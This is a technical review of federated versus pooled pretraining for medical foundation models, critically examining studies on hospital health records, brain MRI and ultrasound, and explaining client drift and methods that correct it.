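The table gives the mean ROC-AUC over the twelve outcomes. The "home" column averages the scores of three models, each tested on new patients at the hospital that trained it. The "another hospital" column averages six transfers, because each hospital's model was tested at the other two.

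| Method | Home hospital | Another hospital | Trained on all three, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, five passes through the data | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.816 |
| Pretrained model, one pass | 0.787 | 0.768 | 0.800 |
| LightGBM | 0.793 | 0.715 | 0.795 |
| Logistic regression on tokens | 0.764 | 0.687 | 0.776 |

At the hospital where the models were trained, the five-pass model beat LightGBM by 0.017 in ROC-AUC. On PR-AUC, which depends more on how well a model finds rare cases, the two were almost level at 0.341 and 0.345. The difference was much larger at another hospital, where ROC-AUC fell by 0.025 for the pretrained model and 0.079 for LightGBM. Burkhart and colleagues conclude that pretrained representations are substantially more portable than conventional supervised models.

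The results differ widely between outcomes, which the averages don't show. LightGBM was better at predicting death at Northwestern, with a PR-AUC of 0.660 against 0.506 for the five-pass model. Among models transferred from the University of Chicago to Beth Israel, the pretrained one was much better at predicting vasopressor use, with a PR-AUC of 0.350 against 0.180 for LightGBM. Models trained at Beth Israel scored about 0.43 with either method.

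Results for the rarest outcomes are unreliable. The University of Chicago's test group has about 4,400 patients, of whom 0.2%, or roughly nine, had low sodium. Three models trained at Northwestern scored 0.515, 0.739 and 0.859 on those patients. The mean gives each outcome equal weight, so the noisy low-sodium result counts as much as the far more reliable one for ventilation.

### Which hospital supplied the labels?

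The comparison between 0.025 and 0.079 is probably uneven, because the pretrained approach appears to have used labelled patients from the new hospital. When the researchers moved a model from the University of Chicago to Northwestern, the pretrained model came from Chicago, but the classifier on top of it could have learned from either hospital's outcomes.

Burkhart and colleagues do not state outright which labels they used for the six transfers, but the evidence strongly suggests that the labels came from the new hospital. They write that they fitted the classifiers on the training subset of each dataset, using representations from a given model. They trained their models with their own software, Cotorra, and the guide in Cotorra's *Transfer learning* describes pretraining on one dataset, running the finished model over the others, and fitting a new classifier on each of them. The code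 in Cotorra's *Scoring* also takes the classifier's training and test patients from the same dataset.

The researchers must have moved LightGBM to the new hospital without refitting it. If they had refitted it on that hospital's outcomes, it would have been the same as the model trained there, with no loss in performance to report. In the move from the University of Chicago to Northwestern, the pretrained approach could therefore learn from the outcomes of about 46,000 Northwestern patients, while LightGBM had none.

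A fairer comparison would give both methods the new hospital's labels or withhold them from both. With the labels, LightGBM can be trained and tested at the same hospital, where it scores 0.793 against 0.785 for the transferred pretrained model. Its lead is larger on PR-AUC, at 0.345 against 0.315. A hospital with tens of thousands of labelled patients would therefore have gained nothing on average by importing the pretrained model instead of fitting LightGBM to its own records. Without the labels, the pretrained approach would need a classifier from the original hospital, and the study reports no results for that setup.

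Burkhart and colleagues did run a test of this kind in the group's 2025 study. They pretrained a model on Beth Israel records, fitted classifiers on Beth Israel outcomes and applied both unchanged at the University of Chicago. They then fine-tuned the whole model on Beth Israel outcomes, and finally fine-tuned it further on 5% of the Chicago stays (about 7,000). The table gives ROC-AUC for the four outcomes.

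| Outcome | Tested at Beth Israel | Moved to Chicago unchanged | Fine-tuned on Beth Israel labels, tested in Chicago | Fine-tuned further on Chicago labels, tested in Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.902 | 0.878 | 0.914 | 0.892 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.783 | 0.651 | 0.750 | 0.727 |
| Intensive care after the first day | 0.795 | 0.529 | 0.615 | 0.766 |
| Ventilation after the first day | 0.853 | 0.610 | 0.675 | 0.808 |

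In Chicago, predictions of death remained accurate, but predictions of admission to intensive care became little better than guessing. The researchers suggest that death looks much the same everywhere, while decisions about intensive care beds and ventilators depend on local policy and how many beds are free. Local labels improved predictions of intensive care admission and ventilator use by 0.151 and 0.133, but slightly worsened the other two. The average gain across all four outcomes was about 0.06.

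That is roughly as large as the pretrained model's whole advantage in the 2026 study, where the two penalties differ by 0.054. Local adaptation could therefore explain much or possibly all of the smaller penalty. The 2025 figures are not enough to determine how much, because the conditions were harsher. The Chicago stays were during the COVID-19 pandemic and the Beth Israel stays were before it. Patients came from the whole hospital as well as intensive care. An automatic check for unusual records classed 48% of the Chicago test stays as outliers, compared with 9% at Beth Israel. The Chicago stays also had about four times as many tokens in the first day.

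The 2026 study still shows that the representations transfer. The small classifier did almost as well on representations from a model pretrained elsewhere (0.785) as on those from a model pretrained locally (0.810). The study does not test whether the predictions would transfer to a hospital with no labels. Fitting each classifier at the original hospital and applying it unchanged would test this without further pretraining.

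### Do more hospitals help?

With five passes through the data, pooling all three hospitals' records raised the mean ROC-AUC from 0.810 to 0.816. The gains were 0.004 at the University of Chicago, 0.009 at Northwestern and 0.003 at Beth Israel, all smaller than the margin of error of about 0.01 on the individual scores. Pooling gave the University of Chicago 5.6 times as many training patients. LightGBM gained only 0.002 on average from pooling and got slightly worse at two of the three hospitals.

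The one-pass model gained more from pooling, 0.013, but pooling also gave it more training. One pass covers 214 million tokens in the pooled records, compared with 60 million in the University of Chicago's own records. A model trained for five passes on the University of Chicago's records scored 0.801 there, compared with 0.790 for the pooled one-pass model. The five-pass models also represented time differently and used added noise to prevent overfitting, so extra training may not account for all of this difference.

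Burkhart and colleagues suggest that records from other hospitals may be redundant, weakly relevant or conflict with local practice. The training objective may contribute, because it also rewards learning one hospital's ordering habits.

Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management*, reached a more favourable result with pooled data on a much larger scale. They pretrained models with up to 2.4 billion parameters on records from over 5 million patients in Taiwan and the United States. The two countries use different codes, and a drug with one code in the American data can have hundreds of billing codes in Taiwan. The researchers mapped both sets to common standards, partly with a large language model, whose low-confidence matches they discarded.

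When training data were scarce, adding records from the other country helped more than repeating the records from one. This is a fairly weak test because repeated records contain nothing new, and it does not show whether patients from a second country help more than the same number of new patients from the first. The finished model was trained outside Stanford, but on six diagnosis tasks there it also beat an earlier model trained on about 2.6 million Stanford records. The comparison used between 1 and 128 positive examples per task. Differences in the models' size and design may explain some of that result.

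The studies also predicted different things. Sun and colleagues used years of diagnoses and prescriptions to predict cancer and heart disease a year ahead, a task where learning from many patients may matter more. The three-hospital study predicted later events in the same intensive care stay, for which the patient's own first day already provides a great deal of information.

### Does federation lose accuracy compared with pooling?

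Federated averaging came close to pooling but lost pooling's small advantage over training at one hospital. For this comparison, Burkhart and colleagues pretrained every model for one pass through the data and ran the federated versions for ten rounds, since more rounds added little. The table gives the mean ROC-AUC on each hospital's test patients.

| Training | University of Chicago | Northwestern | Beth Israel |
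|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on that hospital's records only | 0.770 | 0.794 | 0.798 |
| Pretrained with FedAvg at all three | 0.770 | 0.790 | 0.784 |
| Pretrained with FedAvgM at all three | 0.771 | 0.792 | 0.790 |
| Pretrained with FedAdam at all three | 0.630 | 0.670 | 0.640 |
| Pretrained on the pooled records | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.808 |
| LightGBM on that hospital's records only | 0.787 | 0.793 | 0.800 |

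FedAvg scored 0.011 to 0.024 below pooled training. On average, it also scored 0.006 below the models that each hospital had pretrained alone. LightGBM, trained at one hospital without pretraining, did better than FedAvg at all three hospitals.

FedAvgM and FedAdam change what the server does with the averaged update. FedAvgM adds momentum, so the shared model keeps part of its movement from earlier rounds. Its scores were slightly higher than FedAvg's, but the differences were not statistically significant. FedAdam also adjusts the size of each parameter's step according to how that parameter changed in earlier rounds. It scored 0.132 to 0.168 below pooled training and did worse than even the plain logistic regression on tokens. The researchers do not identify the cause. A poorly chosen server step size is one possibility, because ten rounds leave little time to recover from it.

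Part of FedAvg's shortfall may come from too little training. With batches of 16,384 tokens, one pass through the pooled records takes about 13,000 consecutive steps. In the federation, Northwestern took about 6,600 steps, the University of Chicago 3,700 and Beth Israel 2,800, each on its own copy of the model. FedAvg averages these copies rather than adding up their changes, so the shared model probably made less progress than the pooled one. More passes might close the gap. The three home models improved from 0.787 to 0.810 with five passes and the other changes, but the researchers did not train a federated version the same way.

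The experiment also used centralised records rather than a real federation. MedTech Spectrum's *Federated AI models enable hospitals to train across decentralised patient records* reported that the approach allowed the three health systems to keep their patient records locally, which is true of the method but not of this experiment. The accuracy figures should carry over to a real federation that runs the same steps on the same data, but the experiment does not show how well the three institutions could have run the training across their own networks.

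### The crossover at about 3,000 stays

Federation helped when a hospital had few records of its own. Burkhart and colleagues pretrained local models on growing numbers of stays from one hospital and compared each with a federated model trained only at the other two. With the smallest samples, the federated model generally did better. Local models became competitive after about 3,000 stays, though this number varied by hospital, and they sometimes needed more data to catch up on PR-AUC.

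The University of Chicago contributed about 3,100 stays a year to the study, so a hospital of that size would need roughly a year of records to train a local model that matches the federated one. A hospital with 300 stays a year would need about ten years. Models trained on data from all three hospitals, whether federated or pooled, stayed ahead of local models for longer, but their lead also shrank as local data accumulated. The researchers therefore suggest that a new or small hospital start with the shared model and rely more on local training as its own records grow. A hospital can also take another's finished model and continue pretraining it locally, which needs no federation.

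Two details of the experiment make the figure of 3,000 less certain for a small hospital. The paper describes reducing the number of stays available for pretraining, but does not specify whether the classifier on top also had fewer labelled patients. If the classifier still learned from the hospital's full training set, the experiment simulated a hospital with few records for pretraining but thousands of labelled outcomes, an unlikely combination. The comparison also leaves out LightGBM, which on average outperformed one-pass local pretraining when each hospital used all its data. A small hospital would need that result to choose between joining a federation and fitting a conventional model to its own few hundred patients.

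### Other federated work on records and notes

Much of the other research on federated models of health records in 2025 and 2026 has a different aim. *FedEHR-Gen* (Bai, Song and Li, 2026) trains a model to generate synthetic intensive care records, which hospitals could use to supplement their own data. Most existing generators need hospitals to pool their data, which is often infeasible, but Bai and colleagues report that training a generator directly by federation often collapses or diverges. Their method first aligns the internal representations learned at each hospital, then accounts for differences between the hospitals' data when it combines the models.

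Plain averaging was stable in the three-hospital study, which had large sites and expert-harmonised records. Bai and colleagues had difficulties, which suggests that it may not be stable in every federation. It may also be harder to train a model to generate a realistic series of measurements than to predict the next token.

Recent studies on clinical notes mostly adapt existing language models. *Pub2FedIE* (2026) first trains an adapter, a small set of added parameters, on public biomedical text. Hospitals then jointly adapt it so that a large language model can extract information from clinical notes. *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine* also starts from an existing model. Such models have already learned language broadly from public text. No public collection of comparable size exists for sequences of hospital events, so hospitals have more reason to pretrain together on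 records than on notes.

Legal limits have also kept pretraining on notes inside single institutions. *Federated Learning for ICD Classification with Lightweight Models and Pretrained Embeddings* (2025) followed earlier work by the same team, which had trained a language model from scratch on more than 300,000 emergency department notes from one French hospital. Legal and privacy constraints prevented the team from extending the training to other hospitals. The 2025 study instead used public American notes to simulate a federation of 20 hospitals, whose task was to assign diagnosis codes to the notes.

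The study used 121,344 notes for one version of the coding system and 207,817 for an older version. It kept only codes with at least 10 examples at each simulated hospital, or 200 in all. This filter made the simulated hospitals more alike than real ones and removed the rare diagnoses for which a hospital most needs other hospitals' patients.

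## What has federated pretraining gained on medical images?

The largest reported gains on images come from BrainFedFM, a brain MRI model that Yu and colleagues pretrained in a simulated federation of 42 sites. Across 20 test datasets, it ranked ahead of both a plain federated model and a model pretrained on the same scans pooled in one place. Its lead over the plain federated model is modest but fairly consistent. Its lead over the pooled model is much harder to interpret, because the pooled model did worse on some tests than a model with no pretraining.

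### Hiding the more informative parts of the brain

Yu and colleagues argue that hiding blocks at random, as plain federated pretraining does, treats every part of the brain as equally informative, although some regions change far more with age and some are harder to reconstruct. BrainFedFM therefore makes three copies of every training image and hides half the blocks in each. In one copy it picks the blocks to hide at random, in another it favours blocks whose appearance changes with age, and in the third it favours blocks the model still reconstructs badly.

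Each site makes its age map once, before training. It sorts its scans into five age bands, summarises the brightness and contrast of each block within each band, and gives high scores to the blocks that differ most between bands. The map only influences which blocks to hide, and the model never receives a patient's age. The difficulty map changes every round, with each block's new score set to 90% of its old score plus 10% of its latest reconstruction error. The server merges the sites' maps into a shared one, which each site then mixes into its own.

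The higher a block's priority p, the more likely the site is then to hide it. At full strength, the sampling weight is 1 + 2p^1.5. If priorities run from 0 to 1, the weight is 1 at the lowest priority, about 1.7 at 0.5, and 3 at the highest. Every block can still be hidden, so training covers the whole brain.

### Weighting sites by signal instead of size

BrainFedFM also changes how the server averages the models. Instead of counting scans, the server gives site k a score, ψₖ = sₖ + uₖ, and turns the scores into weights with a function called the softmax:

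wₖ = exp(ψₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ψⱼ)

The server computes each site's weight by raising e to the power of the site's score and dividing by the sum of these values across all sites, so the weights add up to 1. The term sₖ measures how well the site's scans cover the human lifespan. It combines the share of scans with a known age, the number of age bands covered, the range of ages and the number of scans in the emptier bands. The term uₖ measures how badly the model still reconstructs the site's scans, with extra emphasis on the blocks that the shared map marks as important. The server rescales uₖ so that the easiest site gets 0 and the hardest gets 1.

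Both terms lie between 0 and 1, so one site's weight can be at most e² (about 7.4) times another's. Under FedAvg, the largest site (18,682 scans) would have 267 times the weight of the smallest (70 scans).

The largest site is one of five that Yu and colleagues made from UK Biobank, a British research collection. UK Biobank participants are aged 40 to 69, which covers two of the five age bands, and the site's lifespan score can be at most (1 × 0.25 × 0.24 × 1)^¼, or about 0.50. ICBM, an international collection of 1,408 scans from people aged 18 to 90, covers four bands and can reach (1 × 0.75 × 0.60 × 1)^¼, or about 0.82. If the model reconstructs both equally well, ICBM can get about 1.4 times the weight of the largest site with a thirteenth of the scans. The five UK Biobank sites hold 53% of all the scans, so they would get 53% of the weight under FedAvg, compared with 12% if all 42 sites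 had equal weights.

The 42 sites are research datasets rather than hospitals. Besides the UK Biobank sites, five come from ADNI, an American study of Alzheimer's disease, and five from BraTS, a series of brain tumour competitions. Many of these datasets contain scans from machines by all three major manufacturers, so the sites do not differ from each other in the same way that individual hospitals do.

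### Results on 20 test datasets

Yu and colleagues tested the model on 11 classification tasks (such as separating people with and without dementia), four tasks that predict a number (such as age), and five that outline tissue or lesions. They set aside 20% of each dataset for testing, fine-tuned the whole model three times on different parts of the remaining data, and averaged the results. No patient appeared in both the pretraining and the test data.

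The table shows four of the seven models compared. Mean rank is a model's average position among all seven, so a model that came first on every dataset would score 1. Prediction error covers the four tasks that predict a number and is relative to the model without pretraining, with lower being better. The pooled model's averages, apart from its rank, come from its scores on the individual datasets.

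| Model | Mean rank | Balanced accuracy, all labels | Balanced accuracy, 25% of labels | Relative prediction error | Dice score for outlining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 5.23 | 59.8% | 45.6% | 1.00 | 70.7% |
| Pooled pretraining on the same scans | 4.10 | 66.8% | 59.2% | 1.10 | 71.1% |
| Plain federated pretraining | 3.15 | 71.3% | 57.0% | 0.90 | 70.7% |
| BrainFedFM | 1.68 | 74.0% | 61.5% | 0.88 | 72.8% |

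The other three were public models that their developers had pretrained centrally. Their mean ranks were 3.80, 4.35 and 5.70.

BrainFedFM beat plain federated pretraining by 2.7 points in balanced accuracy. Yu and colleagues describe its rank as a 47% gain over the runner-up, but ranks show only the order of the models. BrainFedFM was ahead of plain federated pretraining on 10 of the 11 classification datasets, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole lead. However, two-fifths of the average gain comes from two small datasets. One of them, used to tell cannabis users from other people, has 16 test scans, and its 6.25-point gain amounts to one more scan classified correctly. BrainFedFM was only slightly better at predicting age, with a typical error of 8.65 years on one dataset and 6.80 on another, compared with 8.78 and 6.85 for plain federated pretraining.

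The highest accuracy on a diagnostic task may not reflect anatomy alone. On data from the fourth phase of ADNI, BrainFedFM classified scans as healthy, mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease with a balanced accuracy of 98.5%, compared with 98.9% for the pooled model. Doctors diagnose mild cognitive impairment largely from tests of memory and thinking, and its effects on the brain overlap with normal ageing. Near-perfect separation of 84 test scans therefore raises the possibility that the groups also differed in some other way, such as how they were scanned. The patients were new to the model, but earlier phases of ADNI had supplied some of its pretraining data.

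The study does not show which of BrainFedFM's additions helped. The plain federated model lacked the guided masking, the new site weights and the shared map. Yu and colleagues report no version with only one of them. BrainFedFM also reconstructs three masked copies of each image at every step. If the plain model reconstructed only one, part of the gain may come from extra training.

### Small gains in outlining

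BrainFedFM's average Dice score for outlining across five datasets was 2.0 points higher than that of plain federated pretraining, but most of the gain came from PediDemi, whose test set has three scans. PediDemi contains scans of children with damage to the insulation around nerve fibres. BrainFedFM scored 48.6% on it, and the plain federated model scored 39.9%. On the other four datasets, the average gain was 0.4 points.

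Yu and colleagues report that BrainFedFM had the highest mean Dice score of the seven models, but their scores for the five datasets average 73.1% for VoCo, one of the public models, and 72.8% for BrainFedFM. They suggest that outlining leaves less room for gains because it depends on fine spatial detail and task-specific labels. The encoder also needs a new decoder, which starts from random parameters.

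### Fewer labels and damaged images

Yu and colleagues repeated the tests on the same test sets, fine-tuning on half and then a quarter of the labelled scans. BrainFedFM had the best mean rank, 1.93, in both cases. With a quarter of the labels, its balanced accuracy was 4.5 points higher than that of plain federated pretraining.

Pooled pretraining was more accurate than plain federated pretraining at that point (59.2% against 57.0%), although plain federated pretraining was more accurate with all the labels. BrainFedFM led the pooled model by 2.3 points, but most of that lead came from one dementia dataset with 67 test scans. On the other ten datasets, its lead averaged 0.9 points.

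In a harder test with five labelled examples per class, BrainFedFM had the highest average accuracy on all three tasks that Yu and colleagues tried, but the results were far from clinically useful. It reached 65.4% for multiple sclerosis, against 63.5% for the best competing model for each task, and 60.0% against 58.4% for telling apart two diseases that resemble Parkinson's, where guessing gives 50%. For the three Alzheimer's groups, where guessing gives 33%, it reached 58.8% against 51.5%.

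Yu and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned models on damaged images. They simulated a patient moving twice during the scan, blurred images by halving the resolution and restoring the original size, and added uneven brightness. On the multiple sclerosis task, BrainFedFM's balanced accuracy was 17.4 points higher than the plain federated model's with motion and 9.6 points higher with blurring. On the Parkinson-like diseases, it led by 16.5 points with blurring. On the Alzheimer's task, it led by 11.7 to 14.9 points across all three kinds of damage.

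These gaps are much larger than those on clean images, where BrainFedFM led by 4.7, 1.4 and 1.9 points on the same three tasks. They suggest that guided masking or the new weights make the model more robust to damaged images. The comparison leaves out the pooled model, so it does not show whether federation itself adds robustness. The damage was also simulated, and real motion can affect a scan in other ways.

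### Why did federated pretraining beat pooling?

Federated averaging usually approximates pooled training, so the federated model's clear advantage over the pooled model on the same scans needs an explanation. The study suggests several possible causes but cannot separate their effects.

The influence of small cohorts could explain some of BrainFedFM's lead over pooled training. Every site took 200 steps per round, whether it had 70 scans or 18,682, and BrainFedFM then gave the sites fairly similar weights. Small, unusual cohorts therefore counted for much more than they would in pooled training. This doesn't explain why plain federated pretraining with FedAvg also beat pooling, because FedAvg weighted the sites by size. That gave UK Biobank about half the influence, much as pooled training does if it draws scans at random.

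The federated and pooled models may also have received different amounts of training. The federation took 1.26 million steps in total (42 × 200 × 150), but the sites trained in parallel, so each copy of the model went through only 30,000 in sequence. Neither the paper nor its supplement gives the number of steps for the pooled model. Yu and colleagues state that the plain federated model matched BrainFedFM in data, sites, rounds and local steps, but state only that the pooled model used the same scans. Averaging many copies of the model may also have helped by itself, as Trottet and colleagues suggested for their model of children's clinic visits.

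The third possible cause is the fine-tuning, and there is good reason to suspect it. On the cannabis dataset and on one with three psychiatric diagnoses, the pooled model scored exactly 50.0% and 33.3%, the scores a model gets by putting every scan in the same group. On the dementia dataset it scored 51.2%. These three datasets account for more than four-fifths of plain federated pretraining's lead over pooling in balanced accuracy. On the other eight, the lead averaged 1.1 points.

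Yu and colleagues fine-tuned every model on a given task with the same settings. For the cannabis data, they used ten passes through 54 scans with a learning rate (the size of each training step) of one millionth. So little training may barely change a model, and one that starts further from a good solution would seem to have learned nothing useful.

The age predictions suggest the same. With all the labels, the pooled model's typical error on one dataset was 13.2 years, compared with 9.2 for a model without pretraining. With a quarter of the labels, it did worse on both age datasets than guessing the test group's average age every time. Even a model that ignored the scans should learn to do about that well, so the fine-tuning probably stopped too early. Using fewer labels with the same number of passes also meant fewer training steps. BrainFedFM did no better than guessing the average on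 one of the two datasets.

The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of federation. A fairer one would give the pooled model the same network, masking and number of steps, and choose fine-tuning settings for each model separately. A second pooled model that drew equally from each cohort would show whether the balance between cohorts explains the gain. If it did, a researcher with access to all the scans could get the same benefit without federating. Yu and colleagues show that federated pretraining can produce a competitive brain model from scans that stay in separate stores, but not that it is better than pooling.

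### A million ultrasound images

Federated pretraining has used more images in ultrasound. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Foundation Model for Generalist Ultrasound Artificial Intelligence*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024) pretrained UltraFedFM on about one million images of 19 organs. According to the abstract, they trained it across 16 medical institutions in nine countries.

The list of participants suggests a simulation instead. Fourteen of the 16 are named research datasets, including EchoNet-Dynamic, a Californian collection of heart scans; a set of nerve images from a 2016 competition; and an Austrian set of images of a model fetus used for practice. The other two are collections from Sichuan, where two of the researchers work at a medical college and its hospital. A research team can download published datasets and treat each as a hospital, which is level 2 on Santos and Keane's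 scale. The pretraining used images from many places, but nothing in the list indicates that the institutions behind the published datasets ran any of the training.

Like BrainFedFM, UltraFedFM learns by reconstructing selectively hidden parts of images. It uses texture to choose which parts to hide, and it also trains on deliberately corrupted images. Ultrasound probes produce either rectangular or fan-shaped images, so the training converts images from one shape to the other so that neither dominates.

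Across eight diagnostic datasets, UltraFedFM's average ROC-AUC after fine-tuning was 0.927, compared with 0.884 for plain federated reconstruction and 0.894 for USFM, a model pretrained centrally on about two million images. Jiang and colleagues did not compare UltraFedFM with a model pretrained on the same million images pooled together. Its advantage over USFM could come from the different images or training method, so it is weak evidence about the effect of federation.

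The results for outlining are less reliable. The abstract gives an average Dice score of 0.878, but the scores for the five individual tasks average 0.836. Jiang and colleagues also report that UltraFedFM significantly outperformed USFM at outlining the pubic bone and the baby's head. But they give scores of 0.842 for UltraFedFM and 0.910 for USFM, so either the conclusion or at least one of the scores must be wrong.

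Some test images may also have been in the pretraining data. Jiang and colleagues pretrained UltraFedFM on all 12,400 images in Fetal Planes, a Spanish collection, and then used the same collection as a test. Pretraining did not use the labels, but a model that has already learned to reconstruct the test images has an advantage over one that has not been trained on them.

### How UltraFedFM did in an independent benchmark

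*UltraBench 2* (Radhachandran, Tupper and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ultrasound models on 21 tasks, using the same training and test images for every model. It limited each task to 1,000 labelled training examples, repeated every run five times, and grouped the results into four categories. UltraFedFM was the only federated model in the comparison, which also included DINOv3, a general-purpose model trained on 1.7 billion Instagram images.

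UltraFedFM led none of the four categories, and the leaders were all models trained centrally:

- SAMUS was best at outlining normal anatomy, with a Dice score of 0.826.
- DINOv3 was best at outlining tumours and other abnormalities, with 0.794.
- URFM, which its developers pretrained on about a million ultrasound images, was best at classifying disease, with an F1 score of 0.645. DINOv3's best score there was 0.583.
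- URFM also led on classification tasks that do not involve disease, such as recognising which part of a fetus an image shows.

The gap was small on some tasks, such as normal anatomy, where every model scored at least 0.801 and UltraFedFM was at most 0.025 behind the leader. The leaderboard does not show the effect of federation, because the models also differ in data, design and training objective. It does show that a federated model trained on a million varied images had no clear advantage over models trained on other collections.

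Five of the 21 tasks should have favoured UltraFedFM because they use data from collections in its pretraining list. These include all three classification tasks that do not involve disease, but URFM's pretraining had also included the collections for those three. Radhachandran and colleagues warn that such overlap makes comparisons harder to interpret.

The benchmark also casts some doubt on the earlier tests of UltraFedFM. Radhachandran and colleagues left out a widely used breast collection because of concerns about its quality, and a pancreas collection called LEPset because many of its images carry annotations. Jiang and colleagues had used both. In a comparison with seven ultrasound specialists, UltraFedFM recognised 87.5% of pancreatic cancers, while the specialists recognised between 25% and 62.5%. Its training images of pancreatic cancer came from LEPset, so if annotations are more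 common on images with a tumour, the model could have learned to rely on them. The comparison also used only 80 images for eight diseases.

Pretraining on more images and more variety did not reliably produce better models in the benchmark. In every category, a model pretrained only on 280,000 thyroid images matched or beat USFM and EchoCare, which were pretrained on millions of images of many organs. This weakens the common argument that federating more hospitals will improve a model simply by adding data. Radhachandran and colleagues suggest that image quality may matter more, since the thyroid images came from a private collection. They did not test this directly, and they used the same fine-tuning settings for every model, which may suit some better than others.

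A free general-purpose model may already be good enough for a hospital that wants to outline organs or tumours. The case for pretraining on medical images is stronger for classifying disease, where the best ultrasound model still clearly outperformed DINOv3.

### What these tests measure

Most of these tests measure how easily a model adapts to a new dataset, because researchers fine-tune it on labelled examples from that dataset before testing it. In the main BrainFedFM tests, researchers trained the model on most of each target dataset and tested it on the remaining 20%, so the test patients were new but came from the same source as the training patients.

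This holds even for the two collections that Jiang and colleagues chose because they came from institutions that took no part in pretraining. UltraFedFM had an average ROC-AUC of 0.925 on them, after fine-tuning on 5,662 labelled kidney images from one and 13,940 skin images from the other. The skin task was to judge image quality, not to detect disease.

Jiang and colleagues ran one set of tests without labels from the target dataset, which they call cross-institutional. They fine-tuned UltraFedFM to outline structures in one dataset and tested it on another. But the pairs they describe involve different parts of the body, such as fine-tuning on thyroid nodules and testing on muscle, or fine-tuning on muscle and testing on nerves. A good score would be hard to interpret, and the test does not resemble a hospital using a finished thyroid model on its own thyroid patients.

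Results after fine-tuning are useful to a hospital that has some labelled patients and wants to build its own classifier with fewer of them. They are of very little use to a hospital without labels, because a finished classifier can lose much of its accuracy when it is moved to another hospital, as Burkhart and colleagues' classifier did between Boston and Chicago.

Yu and colleagues already have the data to test directly how well their model transfers from one cohort to another. They used two cohorts for age prediction and two for outlining multiple sclerosis lesions, but fine-tuned the model separately on each. They could instead fine-tune it to predict age in the Chinese cohort (ages 19 to 80) and apply it unchanged to people of the same ages in the American cohort. Testing the plain federated and pooled models the same way would show whether any of the three loses less accuracy on the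 new cohort.

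## What goes wrong when hospitals' data differ, and what repairs it?

When hospitals' data differ, local training pulls each hospital's copy of the model towards the parameters that suit its own patients. The average of the copies can then be worse than a model trained on the pooled data. Researchers call this problem client drift. The harm varies between datasets. Federated averaging worked tolerably on intensive care records and brain scans without repair, but it failed in a study of surgical images, where changing the local training brought the result close to that of pooled training.

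### How client drift arises

In a simple example, two hospitals with equal numbers of patients train a model with a single parameter, w. Hospital A's error is ½w², which is lowest at w = 0. Hospital B's error is 2(w − 10)², which is lowest at w = 10. The average of the two errors is lowest at w = 8. This pooled optimum is closer to B's because B's error rises four times as steeply away from its minimum.

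Suppose the shared model is already at 8, the optimum for the two hospitals combined, and each local step is 0.1 times the gradient. Hospital A's gradient there is 8, so its copy moves down to 7.2. Hospital B's gradient is −8, so its copy moves up to 8.8. If the server averages now, the model stays at 8. If each hospital takes a second step first, A moves down another 0.72, to 6.48, but B moves up only 0.48, to 9.28, because its gradient shrinks faster as it nears its own optimum. The average is now 7.88. After ten steps the copies are at 2.79 and 9.99, and their average is 6.39, so the round has made the model worse.

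Further rounds do not correct this. The table gives the value at which the shared model finally settles.

| Local steps per round | Shared model settles at | Average error of the two hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 24.8 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 31.2 |

With enough local steps, each hospital reaches its own optimum in every round, and the server averages 0 and 10. The result, 5, doesn't depend on how steeply each hospital's loss rises away from its optimum. If the two curves were equally steep, 5 would also be the pooled optimum and the extra steps would do no harm. A neural network has millions of parameters and many separate minima, so the average can also be a model that fits neither hospital's data well.

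*Initialization Is Critical* (2026), a study of forecasting electricity demand, illustrates drift similarly: two participants start from the same model and take three steps towards different optima. *CovFedAvg* (2026) gives a general upper limit on the gap between the averaged model and the model that the same number of pooled steps would produce. The limit is zero for one local step and grows with the number of steps, the difference between the hospitals' gradients, and how sharply each gradient changes as the parameters move. It describes a worst case and quickly becomes loose. In the example above, the limit is 0.2 after two steps, when the real gap is 0.12, and 26 after ten steps, when the real gap is 1.6.

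### What each repair changes

FedProx adds a penalty, (μ/2)·‖w − w_t‖², to each hospital's training objective. The penalty grows with the distance between the hospital's copy w and the shared model w_t that the hospital received. In the example, if both hospitals train to completion in every round, FedAvg settles at 5, while FedProx settles at 6.2 with μ = 1 and at 7.6 with μ = 10. FedProx is slower, though. Starting from 0, the first round takes FedAvg to 5 but FedProx with μ = 10 only to 1.4.

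SCAFFOLD corrects every local step by adding c − cₖ to hospital k's gradient, where cₖ is the hospital's estimate of its own gradient and c is the server's average of these estimates. At w = 8 in the example, the estimates are 8 for A and −8 for B, which average to 0. Hospital A's corrected gradient is w − 8 and B's is 4(w − 8), so both copies stay at 8 however many steps they take.

*Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm* compared seven methods for predicting death in hospital, and SCAFFOLD came first. In a simulated federation of 49 American hospitals, its ROC-AUC was 0.819, against 0.813 for FedAvg and 0.818 for pooled training. When the participants were 12 care units at Beth Israel Deaconess, it was 0.886, against 0.874 for FedAvg. Part of this lead came from SCAFFOLD using a different local optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps). In a control run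 that gave FedAvg the same optimiser, SCAFFOLD's corrections accounted for about 60% of the lead.

In that study, SCAFFOLD worked only with plain gradient descent. The Adam optimiser rescales each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients, which turned SCAFFOLD's correction into a constant push. In the care-unit federation, the model collapsed within three rounds. This matters for pretraining because developers usually train transformers with Adam or a variant, as Burkhart and colleagues did.

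FedBN averages a model's layers across hospitals, except for the batch normalisation layers, which each hospital keeps for itself. These layers, found in many image networks, subtract the average of each internal signal and divide by its spread. If one hospital's scans are brighter than another's, the right averages and spreads differ too. A new hospital has to estimate these values from its own scans before it can use the model. The method applies less directly to transformers, which normally rescale each example separately.

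FedSAM changes the kind of solution that local training looks for. A minimum is sharp if a small change to the parameters raises the error a lot, and flat if it does not. Averaging moves each hospital's copy some distance from where its training ended, so copies in flat minima should lose less. At each step, the hospital computes its gradient g, moves the parameters a small distance ρ in the direction that raises the error fastest, and computes the gradient again there. It then applies this second gradient to the original parameters:

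w_new = w − η · ∇F(w + ρ · g/‖g‖)

Every step therefore takes two gradient computations instead of one.

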